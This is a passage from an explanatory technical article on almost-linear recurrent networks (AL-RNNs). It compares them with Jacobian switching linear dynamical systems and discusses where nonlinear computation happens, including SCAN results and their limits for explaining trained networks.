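Another option is to keep an ordinary recurrent network and approximate it with a switching linear dynamical system, which applies one linear map at a time and switches between maps by a rule. Brenner and colleagues note that these models are often hard to fit and that, in most of them, the output jumps when the map changes. In an AL-RNN, neighbouring maps give the same output on their shared boundary.

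Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, trained a recurrent network and a switching linear model together. An additional function learns to pick out the network's fixed points, and the linear model expands the network around the chosen point. If F is one step of the network with a constant input and h* is a fixed point, the expansion is

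F(h) ≈ h* + J(h - h*),

where J is the matrix of derivatives at h*. The points can form a continuous set, so the number of linear maps does not have to be chosen in advance, and the maps share their parameters.

Errors can arise because the state is too far from h* or because the function returns a point that isn't exactly fixed. For smooth activation functions, the first error initially grows with the square of the distance, while for ReLU networks it is zero inside the region of h*. In the earlier one-unit network, for example, the expansion around the fixed point 0.4 is exact for every positive z, but at z = -0.2 it gives 1.3 instead of 0.9.

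Smith and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic tasks. Because both models train together, the method does not explain an already trained network. The AL-RNN shares this limitation but avoids the approximation error.

### Where the nonlinear work goes

A network can have a nearly linear recurrence and still depend on a lot of nonlinear computation elsewhere. The film reviews were encoded as pretrained word vectors, which already separated positive words from negative ones, and a nonlinear network processed these vectors before they reached the AL-RNN. Trained convolutional layers first processed the digits and spoken commands. The results for these tasks therefore show that a network can combine evidence over time linearly, but they do not show that it can recognise the evidence linearly.

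SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, shows how this work can move around. Brenner and Koppe used one AL-RNN to read the command and another to produce the actions, each with 128 units:

| ReLUs in the reading network | ReLUs in the acting network | Commands translated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% to 30% |
| 0 | 64 | Up to 99% |
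| Any number | 0 | Below 80% |
| 32 | 32 | Over 99.9% |
| 128 | 4 | Over 99% |
| 128 | 128 | About 96% |

The acting network in the fifth row has at most 16 regions, and its codes separate commands that contain "and" from those that contain "after". But the reading network, which has 128 ReLUs, has already done much of the sorting. When both networks had only one to four ReLUs, they did not solve the task reliably.

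Brenner and Koppe also tested Transformers and state-space models without nonlinear activation functions, and these did learn the addition problem. The researchers suggest that access to the sequence through several layers makes linear operations sufficient. But the argument about fixed coefficients applies to any linear map of the whole sequence, regardless of the number of layers, so some other part of these models must be nonlinear. Linear attention, for example, multiplies together quantities computed from the inputs.

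A network with few regions can still be hard to explain. The ECG network has only three regions, but each has a 100-by-100 step matrix. Brenner and colleagues also caution that so few regions may not be enough to describe some systems well.

AL-RNNs are most useful for modeling data or finding one way to perform a task. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) notes that researchers have also used them to learn control policies from reconstructed dynamics. They are less useful for explaining an existing network, because an AL-RNN trained on the same task may solve it differently. For example, ARC's 432-parameter network gets 4.7% of second-argmax questions wrong, and an AL-RNN that answered them all correctly would not explain those errors.
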